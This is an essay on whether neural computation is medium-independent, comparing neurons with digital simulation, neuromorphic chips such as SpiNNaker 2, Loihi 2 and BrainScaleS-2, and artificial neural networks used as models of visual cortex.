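Maintaining the line takes extra equipment, such as the fan a laptop needs to stop heat from disturbing the voltages that count as 0 and 1. Chirimuuta also imagines sending messages by the positions of sheep on a hillside. The sender could fence in a network of paths so that the sheep can stand only where the code allows. The electric fences are expensive, but they would allow goats to replace the sheep. A cheaper method is to let the sheep wander and slowly adapt the code to their habits, which vary with the weather, the terrain and their hunger. This method also conveys more information, but replacing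 the sheep with goats would spoil the messages because goats wander differently.

Chirimuuta's *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) gives a second illustration, using a person's forearm. If only two positions count, the arm sends one bit. If a viewer can tell 16 angles apart, it sends four bits, but noise causes more errors.

Anderson and Piccinini reply that the argument shows only that the brain's way of *implementing* its computations depends on the medium, as every implementation does. The same computation could still run in another medium, using different amounts of resources. They add that properties that carry no code are still useful if they support the ones that do. The reply succeeds against the claim that no other medium could perform the brain's computation, because needing more resources doesn't make it a different computation. It is less effective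 against the claim that brains don't sharply separate what carries information from what doesn't, because without some separation it is unclear what a copy would have to preserve.

### What a copy would cost

Chirimuuta's 2026 paper moves the dispute from what is possible in principle to what is feasible. It calls a system's functionality *practically* medium-independent if two conditions hold:

1. Some formal description of the system could feasibly be implemented in a fundamentally different material.
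2. That description is rich enough to account for all the system's known functional capacities, which for a brain means its cognitive ones.

Existing spiking network models meet the first condition but fail the second, because they leave out chemical signalling. A description that included the molecules might meet the second, but Chirimuuta argues that it would fail the first, because simulating molecular processes on digital hardware takes so much computation. The paper relies here on Rosa Cao's work on the many chemical sensors each neuron uses to respond to its surroundings.

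Suppose that a chemical from nearby cells makes the coincidence detector's membrane leakier, so that v halves every 1 ms instead of every 2 ms. The neuron now fires only when its inputs arrive within 1 ms of each other. The voltage program can reproduce this by adding one number for the size of the leak. If the amount of the chemical depends on blood flow and the recent activity of hundreds of cells, the program needs many more numbers. Chirimuuta expects that simulating a whole brain would take more numbers than any feasible computer could handle.

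This is an empirical prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much molecular detail matters, and cites a greatly simplified model of visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Chirimuuta also notes that a brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, but the two aren't doing the same work. *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) mathematically analyses the computational resources needed to approximate the linear equations of the simplest spiking models on digital hardware. Even if Chirimuuta is right about whole brains, a laptop might still perform the computation of a single neuron with few relevant properties.

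A stronger conclusion would require neural *computation* itself, not just its efficient implementation, to depend on particular chemicals. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) argues that certain neurotransmitters are at least partly vehicles of the brain's computations. If so, either some cognitive operations are not computations, or the brain does not perform the kinds of computation that existing mathematical theories describe, or some neural computations are medium-dependent. Only the third possibility would give us a computation that nothing digital could perform, and the molecule itself would have to matter. If a neurotransmitter matters only because it raises the next cell's voltage by 10 mV, something else with the same effect could replace it.

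### Locks, sprinklers and neurons

Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, makes a different argument against the idea of medium independence. Piccinini defines a vehicle as medium-independent if the rule for processing it depends only on differences along certain dimensions. Maley argues that trying to determine whether a natural system meets this condition leads to a dilemma.

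Too many things count as computing if the test is whether a system responds to some properties and not others. Neurons pass because their firing depends on voltage and not on, say, colour. But a cylinder lock also passes, because its function is to respond to the pattern of heights along a key, whatever the key's colour or metal. Lawn sprinklers pass too, and so does the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates an engine's speed.

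We might instead start with rules that somebody has defined without mentioning a medium, like those of a computer program. This excludes the lock and keeps the calculator, but it also excludes neurons, because nobody defined rules for them to follow.

Maley also rejects Piccinini and Bahar's evidence about spikes. They point out that spike trains look much the same whether a light or a sound causes them, and that silicon circuits could produce them. Maley replies that the similarity concerns the causes of spikes, not the rules neurons follow, and that the point about silicon shows only that more than one mechanism can produce spikes, just as more than one can remove a cork.

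Piccinini and Bahar had argued for excluding the Watt governor on the grounds that it never converts its signals into an internal medium used solely for computing. The same reason would exclude the lock. Maley objects that this requirement is not part of the official definition and might bring back representation, which the mechanistic account was supposed to do without. Anderson and Piccinini still think the similarity of spike trains is good evidence. If the brain converts light, sound and pressure into the same kind of signal, the signal's pattern is probably what matters. This inference seems reasonable, though it is not a proof. It also weakens the other half of the dilemma, because scientists could discover which pattern matters without anyone defining it beforehand.

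A program that reads the heights of a key and displays "open" determines whether the key fits, but the door stays shut, because a lock's job is to hold and release a bolt. If a neuron's job is to release neurotransmitters, neurons are like locks, but if it is to pass on a signal that could take some other form, they are more like calculators. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, finds a general tension here in the mechanistic account, because biological functions depend on what vehicles are physically made of, while computation is supposed to be independent of it.

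### Two senses of medium independence

Part of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in the term "medium independence". Williams points out that Haugeland's medium independence is a property of formal systems, such as chess or a Turing machine. One defines such a system without mentioning anything physical and then asks which physical things implement it. Piccinini instead starts with a physical mechanism and leaves out some of its details, so the result is still a description of that mechanism.

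The coincidence detector might be described formally as a function that takes two numbers and outputs 1 if they differ by at most 2, and 0 otherwise. The timestamp program implements this function, and so does the neuron if we pair arrival times with numbers. A description that only leaves out details might be that the cell sends a pulse when two pulses reach it within 2 ms of each other. This omits ions and proteins but keeps the pulses and the milliseconds. A laptop reading arrival times from a file does not fit this description, because it receives no pulses. The view that digital states can play the role of spikes is therefore much easier to defend in Haugeland's sense of medium independence than in Piccinini's.

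Williams shows that one can reject Piccinini's sense of medium independence and still accept Haugeland's. Maley argues that a description of analog computation must include the medium, because the sizes of physical quantities do the representing. This is compatible with digital computers implementing formal systems. Chirimuuta rejects both senses for brains. Zoe Drayson replies that computing is implementing a formal system, so any computation in the brain is medium-independent by definition. Chirimuuta answers that this makes the claim empty. Engineers designed digital computers to implement formal systems, but brains did not evolve to do so, and a model that omits most of a neuron's details is not evidence that the neuron implements a formal system.

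Chirimuuta is right that we cannot use Drayson's definition to determine whether brains compute. There may also be no single answer for the whole brain. In *The Bases of Cognition* (2026), a symposium by Krickel, Coelho Mollo and Adolfi, Coelho Mollo suggests that whether a medium-independent or medium-dependent explanation is suitable depends on the purpose and the capacity in question.

### Doing a nervous system's job

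Wajnerman Paz (2013), in *Modal Considerations on Information Processing and Computation in the Nervous System*, accepts that actual neural computation is *sui generis* but asks whether it has to be. The paper argues that a process is neural because of its function in the organism, which is negative feedback control. A system performs this function when a departure from a target value causes changes that bring the value back, as when a person who starts to tip over shifts their weight.

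Feedback control doesn't require spikes. Wajnerman Paz describes a device that writes symbols on a tape. When the number of symbols passes a limit, a sensor starts a second device writing on another tape, and each symbol it writes makes the first device erase one, until the first tape is back to its target number of symbols. This device uses discrete symbols, but continuous quantities could also provide feedback control. So neural processing could take place in a digital computer, an analog computer, or even a system that doesn't compute, provided that the system is part of an organism.

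If Wajnerman Paz is right, a digital device could take over a neuron's work but would do it by a different kind of computation. The argument therefore supports replacing neurons with digital parts more than it supports calling the two computations the same. Its main premise is also questionable. Feedback control may be what nervous systems are for, but a theory of memory or vision needs to explain much that a description of feedback leaves out.

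### Whether timing can be written down

Piccinini and Bahar say that neurons produce spike trains "in real time". If neural computation is also medium-independent, something other than a neuron must be able to have the right timing. Here are four candidates for a pair of spikes 2 ms apart:

1. A silicon circuit sends two pulses 2 ms apart.
2. A slower circuit sends two pulses 2 seconds apart, and everything else in it is also a thousand times slower.
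3. Somebody draws two marks 2 cm apart on a strip of paper.
4. A computer file lists the times 11 and 13.

The silicon circuit changes the medium but keeps the timing. Anderson and Piccinini should accept the slower circuit as well, because they allow medium-independent properties to occur at any scale of space or time that has the right degrees of freedom. The paper strip replaces time with length, just as a long flash in Morse code can be written down as a long line. In all three cases, a longer gap between spikes corresponds to a larger physical gap, either in time or in length.

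The file has no such gap. In binary, 11 is 1011, 12 is 1100 and 13 is 1101. Going from 11 to 12 changes three digits, but going to 13 changes only two. A rule that responded to the spacing of pulses could not work on these strings unless a procedure decoded them. Piccinini's definition ties a computation to specific dimensions of variation, and for spike timing that dimension is spacing, so the definition seems to allow the first three cases and exclude the fourth.

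In a comment under *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, however, Piccinini says that neural rules also depend on the information that signals carry. The file carries the same information as the pulses, but Wajnerman Paz gives a good reason to doubt that this is enough to make the computation the same. A predator can learn that prey is near from either a scent or a pattern of light, although the two have no structure in common for a single rule to work on.

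The voltage program falls somewhere between the paper strip and the file. It makes one update for every 0.1 ms of simulated time, so a 2 ms gap takes 20 updates and a 3 ms gap takes 30. At the speed of the cortical simulation by Schöfmann and colleagues, 20 updates would take about 88 microseconds. So the machine has a real gap too, and it grows with the simulated one. But pausing the computer for an hour halfway through would not change the output, because v depends on the number of updates and not on how long they take. One could treat the series of updates as a strip of paper marked off in tenths of a millisecond. This makes the case for sameness stronger than it is for the timestamp program, though the voltage and the spikes within each update are still strings of digits.

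An owl hunting by sound needs an answer within a fraction of a second, so neither the slower circuit nor the paper strip could help it. A laptop that received pulses from two microphones and returned a pulse quickly enough could guide the owl, even though it stored only digits. If the neuron's computation is defined by the spacing of physical events, the slower circuit performs it and the laptop does not. The opposite is true if the computation is defined by the neuron's role in the animal.

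## Does neuromorphic hardware perform spiking computation?

Neuromorphic chips have circuits organized like neurons and synapses, and most of them communicate by spikes. If any existing machine performs a spiking computation rather than simulating one numerically, it is probably a neuromorphic chip. But engineers use the name for very different devices. Some store a neuron's voltage as a binary number in memory, as a laptop running a simulation does, while others represent it with a physical voltage that rises and leaks away.

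### Processors that send each other spikes

Engineers at TU Dresden led the development of SpiNNaker 2, the design closest to an ordinary computer. *SpiNNaker2* (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip with 152 small processor cores, each with its own memory and a short program that can simulate a group of neurons. An arriving spike interrupts the core, which looks up the relevant synapses and calculates their effects. At regular intervals, the core updates the stored voltages and compares them with the threshold. If a neuron fires, the core sends a packet containing a 32-bit number that identifies the neuron, and routers deliver the packet to the cores that need it. An idle core can sleep to save energy.

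Each core runs the same clock-driven simulation that a laptop does. Between cores, however, a physical event occurs only when a neuron fires.

Intel's Loihi 2 replaces the general-purpose cores with digital circuits designed for simulating neurons. According to *Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2* (2021), each core holds the states of up to 8,192 neurons and runs a small program that combines a neuron's stored state with its total input for the current time step. *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) reports that this state has up to 24 bits. The membrane voltage is therefore still stored as a numeral. The spikes are messages between cores, and unlike a biological neuron's spikes, they can carry a whole number as well as indicate that a neuron has fired.

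Loihi 2's cores work without a common clock, but they keep a common count of time steps. They do this by barrier synchronization, in which no core starts the next step until every core has finished the current one (*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, 2025). A step therefore takes longer when there is more to do. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons running on 12 chips. With 1 ms steps, a simulated second took about 0.1 seconds at the lowest level of background firing and 4.8 seconds at the highest. Two spikes 2 ms apart in the model would be about 0.2 ms apart on the chips in the quiet network and almost 10 ms apart in the busy one.

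On Loihi 2, the gap between two spikes is a number of time steps. SpiNNaker 2 can run in real time, with updates at fixed intervals, so it sends packets about as far apart as the spikes they represent, to the nearest step. Its timing is therefore more like a brain's than Loihi 2's is, although its processors are more conventional.

The messages themselves seem to be a weak basis for distinguishing neuromorphic hardware from other chips. In the cortical simulation by Schöfmann and colleagues, cores on machine-learning chips also exchanged lists at every step, giving the identity numbers of the neurons that had fired. A SpiNNaker 2 packet represents one spike and a list represents many, which seems a difference of degree.

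### A capacitor in place of the membrane

BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, works quite differently. A neuron's membrane is a thin insulator between two salty fluids, so it stores charge as a capacitor does, and its open channels let some of the charge leak away. Each neuron circuit on the chip has a real capacitor and a real leak. Let C be the capacitance, g the conductance of the leak, I the incoming current, and V the voltage above its resting level. The capacitor holds a charge of CV, which grows by I and shrinks by gV every second, so

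C dV/dt = I − gV.

Dividing by g gives

τ dV/dt = I/g − V, where τ = C/g.

Suppose C is 2 picofarads and g is 0.1 microsiemens, so the time constant τ is 20 microseconds. A steady current of 40 nanoamperes would hold V at 400 millivolts if the neuron never fired. With a threshold of 300 millivolts, the circuit fires after 20 ln 4 ≈ 27.7 microseconds. The integrate-and-fire neuron that the laptop simulated had the same proportions and took 27.7 milliseconds to fire, a thousand times as long.

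The laptop needed a numeral for the voltage and a rule for updating it. The chip has neither, because charge builds up on its capacitor in the way the equation describes. Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, write that while the network runs, "no differential equation gets solved". *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors*, a review that covers the first version of the system, says instead that the circuits solve their equations implicitly. Both descriptions fit, as they would for the analog computer's oscillator.

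A cold drink warming up obeys the same equation, so obeying it can't be enough for a spiking computation. Unlike the drink, the circuit has a threshold. When V reaches it, the circuit resets the capacitor and sends a digital packet with the neuron's address to other neurons on the chip. Each synapse circuit compares that address with one it has stored, and if they match, it releases a pulse of current onto the next neuron's capacitor. A stored 6-bit weight sets the size of the pulse.

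The address is a numeral, whereas in a brain the fibre that carries a spike determines where it goes. But the network needs no numeral for the time of the spike, because the packet arrives shortly after the spike occurs. The chip therefore cannot be paused like a laptop. If the second of two pulses arrived a millisecond late, the effect of the first would already have leaked away completely.

Because the circuits use physical voltages, no two are quite alike. Pehle and colleagues therefore measure how each neuron's circuit behaves, then adjust its 24 analog settings. Learning is partly digital too. A sensor in every synapse measures how closely incoming spikes coincide with outgoing ones and accumulates the result as an analog quantity. A processor on the chip then reads this measurement, calculates a new weight and writes it into memory.

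Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, say that digital chips "simulate" neurons while analog chips "emulate" them. Their distinction is between representing a neuron's voltage as a number and representing it as a physical voltage. Sandberg and Bostrom use the words differently, and in their sense a digital chip can also emulate an integrate-and-fire neuron.

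### Synapses that store their own strength

A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. If its conductance is g, a pulse of voltage V drives a current gV through it, so the device multiplies the input by a stored weight. A wire that joins several memristors adds their currents. Stronger or repeated pulses can change g, so a memristor used as a synapse can change its weight without a processor writing a new number. The neurons attached to such synapses may be analog or digital.

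These devices are harder to control than ordinary transistors. Chirimuuta cites a review of organic memristors, which often use little power but tend to be slow, behave variably and lose their stored state. The same paper mentions artificial membranes that contain ion channels and behave like memristive synapses. Engineers can also combine memory and processing in other ways. Chik (2026) reports in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* that a Peking University chip, which stores data and computes in a single array, is up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100 processor. Its developers want to use it to model brain structures in real time. Its speed makes it more useful for this, but a fast chip may still represent every voltage by a numeral.

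The table compares the four designs with a laptop. "Physical" means the chip itself has a quantity or event that behaves like the neural one, and "encoded" means the chip stores a numeral that represents it.

| Design | Spikes | Timing | Membrane dynamics | Synaptic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Encoded, as entries in a list | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded |
| SpiNNaker 2 | Physical packets between cores, with encoded addresses | Physical in real-time use, to the nearest step | Encoded | Encoded |
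| Loihi 2 | Physical messages between cores, with encoded addresses | Encoded, as a count of steps | Encoded | Encoded |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Physical packets, with encoded addresses | Physical, but 1,000 times faster | Physical | Mixed: physical measurement, encoded weight |
| Memristive synapses | Depends on the rest of the chip | Depends on the rest of the chip | Depends on the neurons | Physical |

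### The largest machines

The digital designs have grown much larger than the analog ones. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) announced that the SpiNNcloud machine had begun operating with 35,000 SpiNNaker 2 chips and over five million cores. It will simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time, according to *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (Vogginger, 2025). That is about a thousand neurons per core. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reported that the university's spin-off, now named Sparxity, has since installed a smaller system with 656,640 cores at Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre.

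Intel's largest system, Hala Point, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and 1.15 billion neurons, which Intel compares to the number in an owl's brain. Live Science's *China's Darwin Monkey is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* describes a machine with 960 chips that uses about 2,000 watts. Each chip has up to 2.35 million neurons, for a total of about 2.3 billion. SpiNNcloud has a larger stated capacity, despite the article's title.

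| System | Neurons | Speed relative to biology | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNcloud (SpiNNaker 2) | Up to 5 billion | The same | On a prototype chip, about a hundredth of a desktop processor's for one training task |
| Hala Point (Loihi 2) | 1.15 billion | Up to 20 times faster at full capacity | About 7 picojoules per synaptic operation |
| BrainScaleS-2 (one chip) | 512 | 1,000 times faster | 2.4 microjoules per classified image |

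The Hala Point energy figure comes from dividing Intel's maximum power, 2,600 watts, by its maximum rate of 380 trillion synaptic operations a second. The two maxima may not occur together, so the figure is only a rough estimate, but it is plausible. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) gives about 15 picojoules for the first Loihi chip. The BrainScaleS-2 figure isn't comparable, because it is the power of the whole chip, about 0.2 watts, divided by the 85,000 images of handwritten digits it can classify each second.

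### Which chips compute with spikes?

Engineers could set up the coincidence detector, the neuron that fires if two spikes arrive within 2 ms of each other, on each kind of chip. On BrainScaleS-2, they could make the capacitor's voltage halve every 2 microseconds, so the circuit fires if two pulses arrive within 2 microseconds of each other. On the digital chips, a stored number would shrink at every time step instead.

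Piccinini holds that what matters is which vehicles a system processes and by what rule. On this view, there is a strong case that BrainScaleS-2 performs the neuron's computation, because it responds to the spacing of pulses and the voltage that connects them is not a string of digits. This fits Anderson and Piccinini's statement that reproducing neural computations requires neuromorphic chips.

But the statement is too simple for everything that engineers call neuromorphic. SpiNNaker 2 seems to be a hybrid, like the digital differential analyzer, because real pulses with roughly the right spacing pass between cores that process only digits. Loihi 2 looks like a weaker candidate for spiking computation than its name suggests. The actual time between its messages depends on how busy the network is, so a rule that responded to that time would give different answers in a quiet network and a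 busy one. Measuring time in the chip's own steps would help, but by that standard a laptop that counts its updates would also perform spiking computation.

If digital states can play the role of spikes, all these machines perform the neuron's computation, and so does the laptop. The fruit fly model makes this view attractive. It ran more than 100 times faster on Loihi 2 than in a conventional simulation when few neurons were firing, but it followed much the same rules, so it would be odd if moving it to Loihi 2 had changed what it computed.

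BrainScaleS-2 uses both analog and digital representations under Maley's definition of analog computation. The capacitor's voltage rises with the input it represents, so it is an analog representation, while the 6-bit weights are digital. The frequency of the packets could be an analog representation on either kind of chip if the receiving circuits respond to it.

Chirimuuta denies that any of these chips could match a brain's full abilities, but could accept that one performs *some* spiking computation. According to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, whether a chip is conscious also depends on its physical circuits, not on the program it runs.

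### Running a thousand times too fast

A circuit with a 20-microsecond time constant could do what a neuron with a 20-millisecond one does, because shrinking every time in the network by the same factor preserves the order and relative spacing of the spikes. Anderson and Piccinini should therefore accept a fast circuit for the same reason as a slow one. The acceleration is also a side effect of the materials. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) explains that large currents and small capacitors kept the first BrainScaleS circuits from reaching the long time constants they would need to interact with the world in real time.

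That is a limitation for anything that has to use its computations. An owl hunting by sound could not use the accelerated coincidence detector directly. If signals from its two ears arrived 1 ms apart, the first signal's effect would have halved 500 times before the second arrived. Engineers could add a device that recorded the signals and replayed them a thousand times faster, but it would have to store their timing.

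Pehle and colleagues describe two ways around the problem. One is to speed up the environment too, by simulating it. They adapted a model of how bees find their way home and ran the bee's surroundings on the chip's own digital processors. A journey that would take 200 seconds took 0.2 seconds. The other is to build a fast robot. They connected the chip to a small one that uses the kind of actuators found in hard drives to move light sensors over an illuminated surface and find the brightest point. Even so, the robot took about 10 ms to swing back and forth, which is equivalent to 10 seconds at the chip's accelerated speed.

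If relative timing defines the computation, the objection therefore gives little reason to deny that the accelerated computation is the same. The objection is much stronger if, as Wajnerman Paz argues, a computation is neural because of the job it does in an animal. On that view, the robot is a better candidate for neural computation than the simulated bee because the chip's output changes what the robot's physical sensors detect, though neither is an organism.

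### Simplified neurons and missing chemistry

The circuits on BrainScaleS-2 can follow a model that extends integrate-and-fire with a sharp upswing in voltage near the threshold and an adaptation current that depends on the neuron's recent activity. By changing the settings, Pehle and colleagues made the circuits fire once and fall silent, fire in regular bursts, or burst only after a delay. They also joined circuits to imitate dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. In one arrangement, a distant input followed by a nearby one triggered a spike more easily than the same inputs in the opposite order. *An Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Hardware System Emulating NMDA- and Calcium-Based Non-Linear Dendrites* (2017) describes circuits for two kinds of electrical event that occur in real dendrites.

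These additions still leave out a great deal. Pehle and colleagues say they built a replica of the "most commonly used reductionist view of the biological brain". A capacitor can obey a neuron model perfectly even if the model is wrong about neurons. A simplified neuron may still perform a spiking computation, just as a machine that can add but not multiply still adds. But the simplification casts doubt on whether the chip performs the *brain's* spiking computation, and analog circuits have no special advantage in that respect. A laptop running a more detailed model could follow the brain's rules more closely, even though its vehicles are less like the brain's.

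In the 2026 paper on neuromorphic computing, Chirimuuta makes this point most forcefully about chemistry, arguing that no neuromorphic design counts as brain-like unless we ignore chemical signals and treat neural processing as electrical. Chirimuuta draws on the work of Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who hold that local chemical reactions do most of the brain's signalling because they use little energy, while spikes, which use more, are for messages that must be fast, precise and long-range. If so, a chip that copied every spike exactly would still miss most of the brain's signals.

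Engineers have found substitutes for a few of the molecules that neurons respond to. According to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), the first Loihi had special reward spikes that carried positive or negative numbers to its synapses to guide learning. These are a reasonable substitute for a chemical whose only relevant effect is to signal to synapses that something went well or badly. They do little to replace the many other molecules, which is a limitation unless most of those turn out not to matter for cognition.

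Chirimuuta concludes that matching human intelligence would probably require living cells, and says that neuromorphic engineering has not yet explored neural tissue. Companies have begun to do so. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reports on a rack of 20 biological computers in Singapore. Their maker, Cortical Labs, says each draws about 25 watts. The neurons in such devices have their own chemistry but lack the organization of a brain. The devices would be good evidence for Chirimuuta's view if they could learn or adapt in ways that silicon networks of similar size could not, even after engineers made those networks more detailed.

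### Chips at other work

Most neuromorphic chips are used much of the time for tasks that no brain performs. Researchers have used Loihi 2 to run a language model and to fit geometric models to data. Intel says that Hala Point is "not intended for neuroscience modeling", and Sandia National Laboratories planned to use it for problems in device physics and computer science. SpiNNaker 2 has circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in conventional artificial neural networks.

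Even BrainScaleS-2 has a mode without spiking neurons. Users can switch off the leak and the threshold, so that a capacitor only adds up the charge it receives. In this mode the chip multiplies vectors by weight matrices. Pehle and colleagues used it to recognise handwritten digits with 98.0% accuracy, compared with 98.1% for an ordinary processor running the same network with weights of the same precision. The capacitor still does the addition physically, but the time between inputs no longer matters, so the computation is analog but not spiking.

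We therefore can't classify a chip once and for all, because the same circuit performs a spiking computation in one configuration and not in another. But a computation can be spiking even if no animal evolved to do the task. Cramer and colleagues also trained BrainScaleS-2 to recognise handwritten digits with spikes, and it kept its accuracy of about 97% with only some 20 spikes per image in the network's middle layer. With so few spikes, the result had to depend on when individual neurons fired instead of how often.

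## Do artificial neural networks compute in their own right or only model brains?

Most artificial neural networks, including those behind chatbots and image recognition, run on graphics processors as long series of multiplications and additions, without spikes or neuromorphic chips. Their designers took the idea of connected units from the brain, but a network models a brain only if somebody uses it to represent one. Whether it computes depends on what the hardware does, regardless of how anyone uses the network.

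### Two inputs and two rectifiers

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results along with a fixed number called a bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the rectifier, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and a layer of two rectified units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

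All four weights are 1, and the biases are 0 and −1. An output unit then calculates y = h₁ − 2h₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. This function is exclusive or (XOR), which *Building Logic from Neurons* gives as the simplest function that a single McCulloch–Pitts neuron cannot compute. Engineers rarely choose weights by hand. They use a training program that compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, usually by backpropagation.

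A graphics processor can handle all four cases together. Let the four pairs of inputs be the columns of a matrix X, and put the weights in a matrix W and the biases in b. The layer is then

H = max(0, WX + b).

Multiplying W by X gives two identical rows, 0 1 1 2. Adding the biases changes the second row to −1 0 0 1, and the rectifier replaces its −1 with 0. Adding −2 times the second row to the first gives 0 1 1 0, the four answers. Each entry in WX depends only on one row of W and one column of X, so the processor can calculate thousands of entries at once. Large networks have billions of weights and some further operations, but most of their computation is matrix multiplication.

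*Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* contrasts these matrix operations with detailed biophysical models of neurons. Our layer has no time constant, leak, or reset.

### Real numbers and finite digits

When a laptop runs a neuron model, it is unclear whether the laptop's numerals can perform the function of a cell's voltage. The XOR network doesn't raise this problem, because it is defined only in terms of numbers and operations on them. A processor that adds 1 and 1, subtracts 1 and rectifies the result has done what the definition requires. The network is a virtual machine, like the simulated adding machine, but it need not imitate any earlier device.

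An artificial neural network need not be digital. Marvin Minsky built an early trainable network, SNARC, out of tubes, motors and clutches, and BrainScaleS-2 uses capacitors. The encyclopedia article *The Computational Theory of Mind* therefore overstates the case when it says that every neural network ever physically constructed has run on a digital computer.

One could object that a graphics processor only simulates the true network, because textbooks define most networks with real numbers, which can have endlessly many digits, while the processor often keeps only 16 or 32 bits of each. In *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, Sprevak answers a similar objection about brains with the example of a pocket calculator. The addition function covers every pair of numbers, but a calculator can add only those with few enough digits. We idealise the calculator when we say that it computes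 addition, yet it is one of the clearest cases of computing. In *From Computer Metaphor to Computational Modeling*, Miłkowski (2018) points out that we also idealise laptops and phones when we call them universal machines, since none has unlimited memory.

Sprevak's other example is the optimizing compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. It may reorder the steps or replace a calculation with a table of stored answers, but engineers still describe the machine as running the algorithm they wrote. Software for neural networks makes similar changes. For instance, it might add the biases and rectify in a single operation, which gives us no reason to deny that the processor computes the layer.

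Sprevak argues against Chirimuuta, who treats computational models of the brain as analogies. In the comments under Sprevak's post, Chirimuuta agrees that calculators literally compute, because engineers built them to, but doubts that evolution worked like an engineer. Sprevak suggests that it might have, since animals face computational problems in surviving and natural selection would favour brains that solve them. Chirimuuta's reason for saying that calculators compute also supports the claim that artificial networks do, whoever is right about brains, because engineers built graphics processors to do the arithmetic these networks use.

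Engineers choose a neural network's arithmetic but not its final weights, so they may not know what procedure a trained network uses to tell cats from dogs. They have to investigate it by experiment, much as neuroscientists investigate a brain.

### Which networks compute?

*Some neural networks compute, others don't* (Piccinini, 2008) divides neural networks into those that compute classically, those that compute non-classically and those that do not compute. *Computation vs. information processing* (Piccinini and Scarantino, 2010) explains these terms more fully. Roughly, classical computation means processing strings of digits by a fixed, step-by-step algorithm.

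Ordinary digital computers compute classically, and Piccinini counts them as neural networks because they are very large networks of logic gates. Our XOR network would also be a network of logic gates if we replaced the rectifiers with thresholds of 1 and 2. The hidden units would then be an OR gate and an AND gate, and subtracting the AND output from the OR output would still give the right answers.

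A network computes non-classically if a rule relates its input strings to its output strings but the network does not follow a fixed algorithm to get from one to the other. Shagrir's network for placing queens on a chessboard could be an example if somebody built it from analog circuits. We could read its final pattern as a string of digits, one for each square, but the voltages would settle into that pattern smoothly rather than in separate steps. Piccinini and Scarantino count standard backpropagation networks as digital and deny that digital computation has to follow an algorithm step by step.

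On this classification, the networks that do not compute are those that don't turn strings of digits into other strings by a rule. Piccinini wrote in 2008 that brains "may well fall into this last class". The 2008 paper uses "compute" in the sense of computability theory, which covers only digital computation, so this remark is consistent with Piccinini's later view that neurons compute. Piccinini's blog post *There Are Many Kinds of Computing Systems* uses the broader notion of generic computation, so it counts networks that operate on analog vehicles as computing systems.

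How a network is classified can depend on its hardware. A graphics processor simulating the analog queens network might place each queen on the same square as the analog network does, but it would do so by executing a fixed list of instructions. A backpropagation network on a graphics processor also runs this way, so its computation is classical at the processor's level, however we describe the network as a whole. For most networks in use today, the distinction between classical and non-classical computation therefore seems less important than the one between digital and nondigital, and these networks are clearly digital.

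### Networks as models of visual cortex

Neuroscientists also use artificial networks to represent parts of the brain. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes "digital twins" of neurons in two areas of the macaque's visual cortex: V1, where the cortex begins processing images, and V4, a later stage. The researchers recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while monkeys looked at natural images. For each neuron, they fitted a formula that predicts its response from the activity of a layer in an existing image-recognition network. On images not used in fitting, the correlation between the predictions and the neuron's average response exceeded 0.4 for 443 of the V1 neurons but only 205 of the V4 neurons.

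The layer does the same arithmetic here as when it helps label photographs. The researchers added the readouts and used their outputs to represent neural responses, so the digital twin is a model of a neuron, as the weather program is a model of the atmosphere. It can be a poor model, but the layer would compute just as much even if it predicted V4 responses badly.

In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) compared more than 600 vision networks with eight sets of brain recordings, from electrodes in monkeys to scans of people. For each brain region, they picked one layer of each network and fitted a weighted sum of its activity to the recorded responses. They scored each network by how well these sums predicted responses to other images, after allowing for noise in the recordings.

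More training improved the fit until it plateaued. A network's design mattered most when it had little training. At that stage, CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections inspired by biology, did well, while vision transformers, which are newer and resemble the visual system less, did badly. With more training the gap narrowed, and transformers could overtake CORnet-S. The largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the weighted sums. This doesn't change the network itself, so a network's score depends heavily on the fitting as well as on the network.

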